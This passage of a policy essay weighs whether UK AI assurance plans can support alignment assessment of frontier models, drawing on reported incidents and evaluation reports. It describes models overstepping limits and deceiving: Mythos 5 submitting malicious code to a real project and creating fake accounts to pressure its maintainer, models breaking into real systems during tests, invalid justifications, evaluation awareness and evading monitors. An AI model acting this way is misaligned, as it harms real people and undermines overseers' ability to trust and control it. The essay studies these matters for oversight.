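It would also make independence harder. An assessor who spends a year among a company's staff may come to share their view of what is normal, and the company would control much of what she could publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect genuine secrets, but readers can't tell which. Burnham replied that the companies he had been talking to, including Anthropic, were also worried about the lack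 of guardrails.

The practical obstacles for a private firm would be funding and recognition. A firm paid by the developer would depend on the company it was assessing, and nobody has announced a budget for governments to pay instead. Governments would also need a way to decide which firms were good enough. UKAS does not accredit anyone to assess frontier models, and the consortium has not yet published the skills such an assessor would need. Governments already trust AISI staff, but its hundred or so experts could not work permanently inside every large developer and also continue their own tests.

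AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency. If those standards define who counts as an independent assessor and what they may see, private firms will be able to judge whether the frontier assessment business is worth entering.

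## Whether the plans reach alignment assessment of frontier models

A British firm assessing the alignment of frontier models would need to do quite different work from auditing the company that sells the application sorter. AISI's (2026) investigation of why a model had acted against real people shows what such an assessment requires and how much of that the British plans would provide.

### What developers check themselves

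Most alignment assessment happens inside AI companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, covers the usual parts of such an assessment. The model has two names, each with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while vetted users of Claude Mythos 5.1 face fewer restrictions in fields such as biology.

Anthropic reviewed records of the model's training and of its work during an internal trial. It ran an automated audit, which puts a model through many invented situations and scores its behaviour. It tested the model's honesty, studied its internal workings and looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Finally, it measured how well the model could evade safeguards if it tried, for instance by completing a hidden task alongside the official one.

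Monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered, or fewer than 100 per million. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no independent goal. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the low count less reassuring.

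Anthropic uses these results in a longer argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which makes eight claims about the danger from misaligned models, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The alignment assessment is one of four supports for another claim, that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

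Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. METR, an American non-profit, tested how far the model could speed up AI research, and another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, has separate sections on METR's work and on testing by AISI.

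### AISI's investigation of Mythos 5

The best-documented British example began by accident on 28 July 2026, when, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had been measuring how well AI agents could hack. The agents' task, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

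AISI reviewed 122 runs of this challenge by several models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and the other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

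Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This rate comes from a single challenge with a particular set-up, so it does not show how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers while doing other work. AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how six AISI researchers then tried to find out why it had happened. They rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, in which the model could attack without reaching anyone real. They watched what it did, read its reasoning and questioned it about what the task allowed. AISI published the results on 23 October, so the investigation took at most twelve and a half weeks.

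Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

The second finding matters more. If a model sincerely believes everyone it meets is simulated, an attack might be a factual mistake. That excuse fails when the same model can say that the people are real. This still doesn't prove that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone, since a model focused on a task may not act on everything it can state when asked. But an assessor who had only counted attacks would have missed the discrepancy.

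Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Someone who checks a model's reasoning for bad intentions may find an innocent-looking explanation instead. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

In the rebuilt test the people really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct and the researchers had to judge whether its reasons were sound. That takes more skill than marking an answer right or wrong, and two assessors might disagree.

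AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it was also investigating an incident in its own test, so it had an interest in how blame was divided between the model and the set-up. Anthropic had the opposite interest and published its own analysis the same day, calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Because their interests were opposed, their agreement makes this finding more credible than it would be from either alone.

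### When the model suspects a test

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. As XenoSpectrum explains, the improvement could come from better training or from models detecting that they are being evaluated.

In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's recognition that it was being tested influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to the blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The measurement draws on the model's internal workings, so it can detect suspicions that the model never states. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

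A little algebra shows why both matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests. It tampers with other people's software at rate *q* when it recognises a test and at rate *p* when it thinks the work is real. The assessor observes only the mixture:

observed rate = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

If the assessor sees tampering in 1% of runs and the model never tampers when it recognises a test, then *q* is zero and *p*, the tampering rate in work that the model thinks is real, is 0.01 ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. *p* would be about 1.8% if the model recognised the test in 43% of runs, and 10% if it did so in 90%. If the model recognised every test and behaved perfectly, the assessor would learn nothing about *p*.

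A test can also make a model look worse than it is. The model might tamper only when it thinks nobody real will suffer, in which case *p* is zero. Mythos 5 gave this kind of reasoning, but it did so on the live internet and about a real person. An assessor therefore also needs to know how often a model mistakes real work for a test.

In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. For awareness of being tested to explain the whole drop, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise at least 62.5% of the simulations as tests and take no severely harmful action in any of those. Its awareness score on the general audit was 35%. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that training probably caused part of the drop. Anthropic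 cautioned that the simulations do not predict real-world behaviour.

### What the assessors needed

The case suggests five needs, and an assessment that lacks any one of them loses much of its value:

- Skills: people who can build a realistic simulation, judge a model's reasoning and keep a dangerous model contained.
- Access: the model with its safeguards off, its reasoning, and records of what it did in the original runs.
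- Method: a way to tell a misunderstanding from a willingness to do harm, and to allow for models that notice tests.
- Independence: assessors who neither depend on the developer nor have to defend their own earlier work.
- Consequence: somebody with the duty and the power to act on a bad result.

Access to records affects which incidents an assessment finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that an outside evaluation company had built. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a batch that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth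 incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing records for an outsider had exposed a gap in the company's own earlier search. But few outside firms could repeat a search on that scale without AI, and a firm that used Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour would need to show that Claude could recognise it.

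The consequence in the Mythos 5 case was modest. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low. It raised the rating to low for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents, and released the model. Anthropic did respond to evidence, but it decided both the rating and its consequences itself.

METR's work also illustrates that the company decides what an outside assessor's estimate means. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz disagreed, but tentatively accepted that the misalignment risk was low.

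### The British instruments against the five needs

The table judges each instrument as it stood in December 2026. "Could" marks work that its owners have planned or could reasonably add.

| Instrument | Skills | Access | Method | Independence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Could make assessors admit gaps | Misses | Misses | Could meet in part | Could oblige assessors to report bad results |
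| Skills framework | Could meet | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Access map | Misses | Could define it, but not compel it | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Meets for governance only | Meets for records and staff | Misses | Meets | Suspension, but only for management failures |
| NPL's centre | Could help | Misses | Could meet in part | Could help by comparing laboratories | Misses |
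| AISI | Meets | Meets when developers agree | Meets in part | Meets in part | Misses |

Only the certificate and AISI already meet any of the needs, even in part, and neither came out of the 2025 roadmap. The roadmap's own measures could meet some needs but do not yet. This is partly a matter of time, since the consortium has until June 2027 and NPL until 2030. But the last column will stay empty unless the government gives someone the power to act.

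The skills framework could also cover alignment assessment, though it may not be intended to. The Turing Institute's study calls for assessors to have deep technical knowledge, but that requirement is too general for alignment work. A better one would draw on the AISI case. An examiner could give candidates a record of a model's reasoning and ask which of its reasons for believing it was in a simulation were sound. Candidates could also design a test environment and explain how they would stop the model from getting out of it.

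The five kinds of information in DSIT's access map include a system's outputs and parameters, but they do not mention a model's reasoning or versions of it without safeguards, both of which were important in the AISI case. The consortium could easily close this gap. Anthropic already lets some outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without its training to avoid harm, so asking for this would not require a new form of access.

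NPL could help most where AISI and Anthropic disagree. It could arrange for two teams to run the same simulation on Mythos 5 and on a newer model, with an agreed measure of how often each model recognises that it is being tested. The teams might still disagree about the role of training, but they would be working from the same results.

AISI's method counts only partly towards alignment assessment because much of it is private or unfinished. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a team that studies whether models are inclined to take severely misaligned actions, such as trying to escape human control permanently. The team borrows fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries, in which an analyst starts from an accident and works back through the failures that would have to combine to cause it. It also splits large dangers into smaller abilities that it can test. For example,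 one set of 50 tasks covers the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Some of AISI's methods are too sensitive to publish, so private assessors cannot learn them.

### What the roadmap's wording supports

The 2025 roadmap never uses the words "alignment" or "frontier", but it discusses transformative AI, a fund for assuring highly capable systems, "white box" access and a pilot with a frontier developer. A reader of only the innovation passages could reasonably conclude that the UK government wanted private firms to assess the most powerful models.

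The passages on quality and skills give a different impression. They put certification of AI products out of scope, suggest starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature, and use a study of auditors as the guide to skills. This doesn't exclude technical work, since the roadmap counts technical assessment as a kind of audit. But if the order follows maturity, alignment assessment will be among the last areas covered.

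The sentence about AISI is the hardest to interpret. The UK government wrote that AISI focuses on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain". This could mean that AISI covers frontier models and the market covers everything else. But the entire value chain includes the companies that build frontier models, so, read literally, assurance overlaps with AISI's work and extends beyond it.

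The literal reading fits the innovation fund better, because DSIT probably would not have set up a fund for highly capable systems if it had left them entirely to AISI. Most likely, DSIT wanted research on frontier assurance soon and a profession for ordinary assurance first, but never set out how the research would contribute to the profession. Officials' later actions are consistent with this: NPL's contract mentions highly capable systems, but the consortium's core group includes nobody who tests them for a living.

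### Starting with ordinary buyers

There is a good case for beginning with governance. Most organisations that need assurance are banks, hospitals and employers, not frontier developers, and they want to know whether a product is lawful, suitable and properly managed. A profession also needs enough customers to support training, examinations and a register, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

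The incidents of 2026 strengthen this case in one respect. In AISI's test, staff had switched on internet access and run the agents without their usual safeguards. In Anthropic's test, an outside company had connected a system that was meant to be sealed to the internet. A competent governance auditor would have asked who approved the connection and how anyone would notice if an agent misused it. Those questions might have prevented the harm more cheaply than a study of the model's reasoning.

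Some outside scrutiny of frontier developers also needs no access. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre on AI security, compared that document with four earlier Anthropic system cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent the documents were and how far a reader could verify them, but did not test the models. A British assurance firm could already sell the same service to a pension fund or public body considering whether to rely on such a document.

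The case's weakness is that it separates ordinary buyers from frontier models. Fable 5.1 is on general sale and has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1. If the vendor of the application sorter rebuilt its product on such a model and let it contact applicants' former employers, an agent asked to check references quickly might invent an identity to get an answer. The employer who bought the sorter would be an ordinary customer with an alignment problem, which an auditor who checked only the vendor's policies would probably miss.

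Governance is therefore a reasonable place to start, provided that the profession doesn't define itself as governance.

### Leaving frontier models to the state

Others would leave frontier assessment to AISI, which has the experts, access to classified information and working relationships with developers. The tests can be dangerous, and making them safer after the July incident took several AISI teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A ten-person company would not have the staff or backing for that, and an insurer might reasonably refuse to cover it.

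The same incident also shows the risk of relying on one assessor. If AISI had been the only body able to investigate, the public would have had to rely on its account of a failure in its own test. Anthropic's parallel report helped, but the company had its own interest in the outcome. A qualified firm with no stake in the incident could have reviewed both the model and the test.

A state assessor can also lose its access. eWeek reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testing before release, although it had allowed AISI to test Mythos 5 while that model was restricted to selected American organisations. Private firms would have had no better claim to access. But once a model is on sale, anyone can test the public version, so having more competent testers is useful at that stage.

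AISI is also too small to check every product built on a frontier model. It might find that a model sometimes invents identities under pressure, but someone else would have to check whether the new version of the sorter creates that pressure and whether the vendor's controls stop the model from inventing identities.

### Joining the two

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want AISI to become the anchor of the private assurance market. They argue that AISI can't count on continued access to unreleased models, so it should develop other ways to be useful, such as helping assurance firms become trusted providers.

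Under the proposal, AISI would keep developing Inspect, its free evaluation software, until public bodies, firms and developers all used it as a standard tool. It would also help create customers for evaluation firms. Some buyers, especially in critical national infrastructure, will want domestic firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. AISI would help write the requirements, UKAS would approve the firms that met them, and government buyers could choose from a list of approved firms. Approval would also help those firms win private contracts.

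Unlike the 2025 roadmap, this would give buyers a reason to pay for technical assessment and have people who test models decide what a tester must be able to do. It would also avoid part of the access problem. For example, an electricity company that wants to use an AI agent can let an assessor test the agent in a copy of its own network. The assessor doesn't need the developer's permission to see what the agent does there, but she would still want its full reasoning, which the developer may not show to customers.

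Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UKAS could "certify" firms, though they are describing accreditation. Besides a list of requirements, UKAS would need a way to test whether a firm could find a misaligned model. AISI could provide this test by keeping a few models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. An applicant would receive some of these and some ordinary models, without knowing which was which, and report what it found. UKAS could refuse firms that missed obvious faults or raised false alarms about sound models. This would be a harder and fairer examination than one based on CVs but, like any test built on planted faults, it would not show whether a firm could find faults unlike the planted ones.

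They overstate the existing market by crediting the organisations that grew up around AISI and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Those are DSIT's figures for the whole assurance market, and most of the firms in it have no evident connection with AISI. They also give 2030 as the date for the roadmap's forecast of nearly £20 billion, but the roadmap's date was 2035. The argument for joining the two kinds of work still holds, but probably far fewer British firms are ready to meet AISI's requirements than the figures imply.

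The larger difficulty is AISI's limited staff time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the new role would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. They note that moving away from pre-release tests would free some capacity. For alignment, the loss would outweigh the gain, because a developer can still retrain or withhold a model that fails before release, whereas an assessor who finds the same fault in an electricity company's agent can only warn one customer. The government would do better to give AISI extra staff for the assurance work, perhaps funded from the £500 million in the Budget, than to take them from its evaluation teams.

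Specialist evaluators would also have to want the arrangement. METR's head of policy was one of the 15 people interviewed for *Going pro?*, but those interviews ended more than six months before the roadmap appeared, so the interviewees were not responding to it. METR already works with Anthropic without any British credential. Apollo Research, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri name as part of the British ecosystem, studies the kind of goal-directed misbehaviour that an alignment assessor would look for. A place on a register would add little to the reputations of evaluators like these. They would have more reason to join a scheme that offered access to models or government contracts, but the consortium can currently offer neither.
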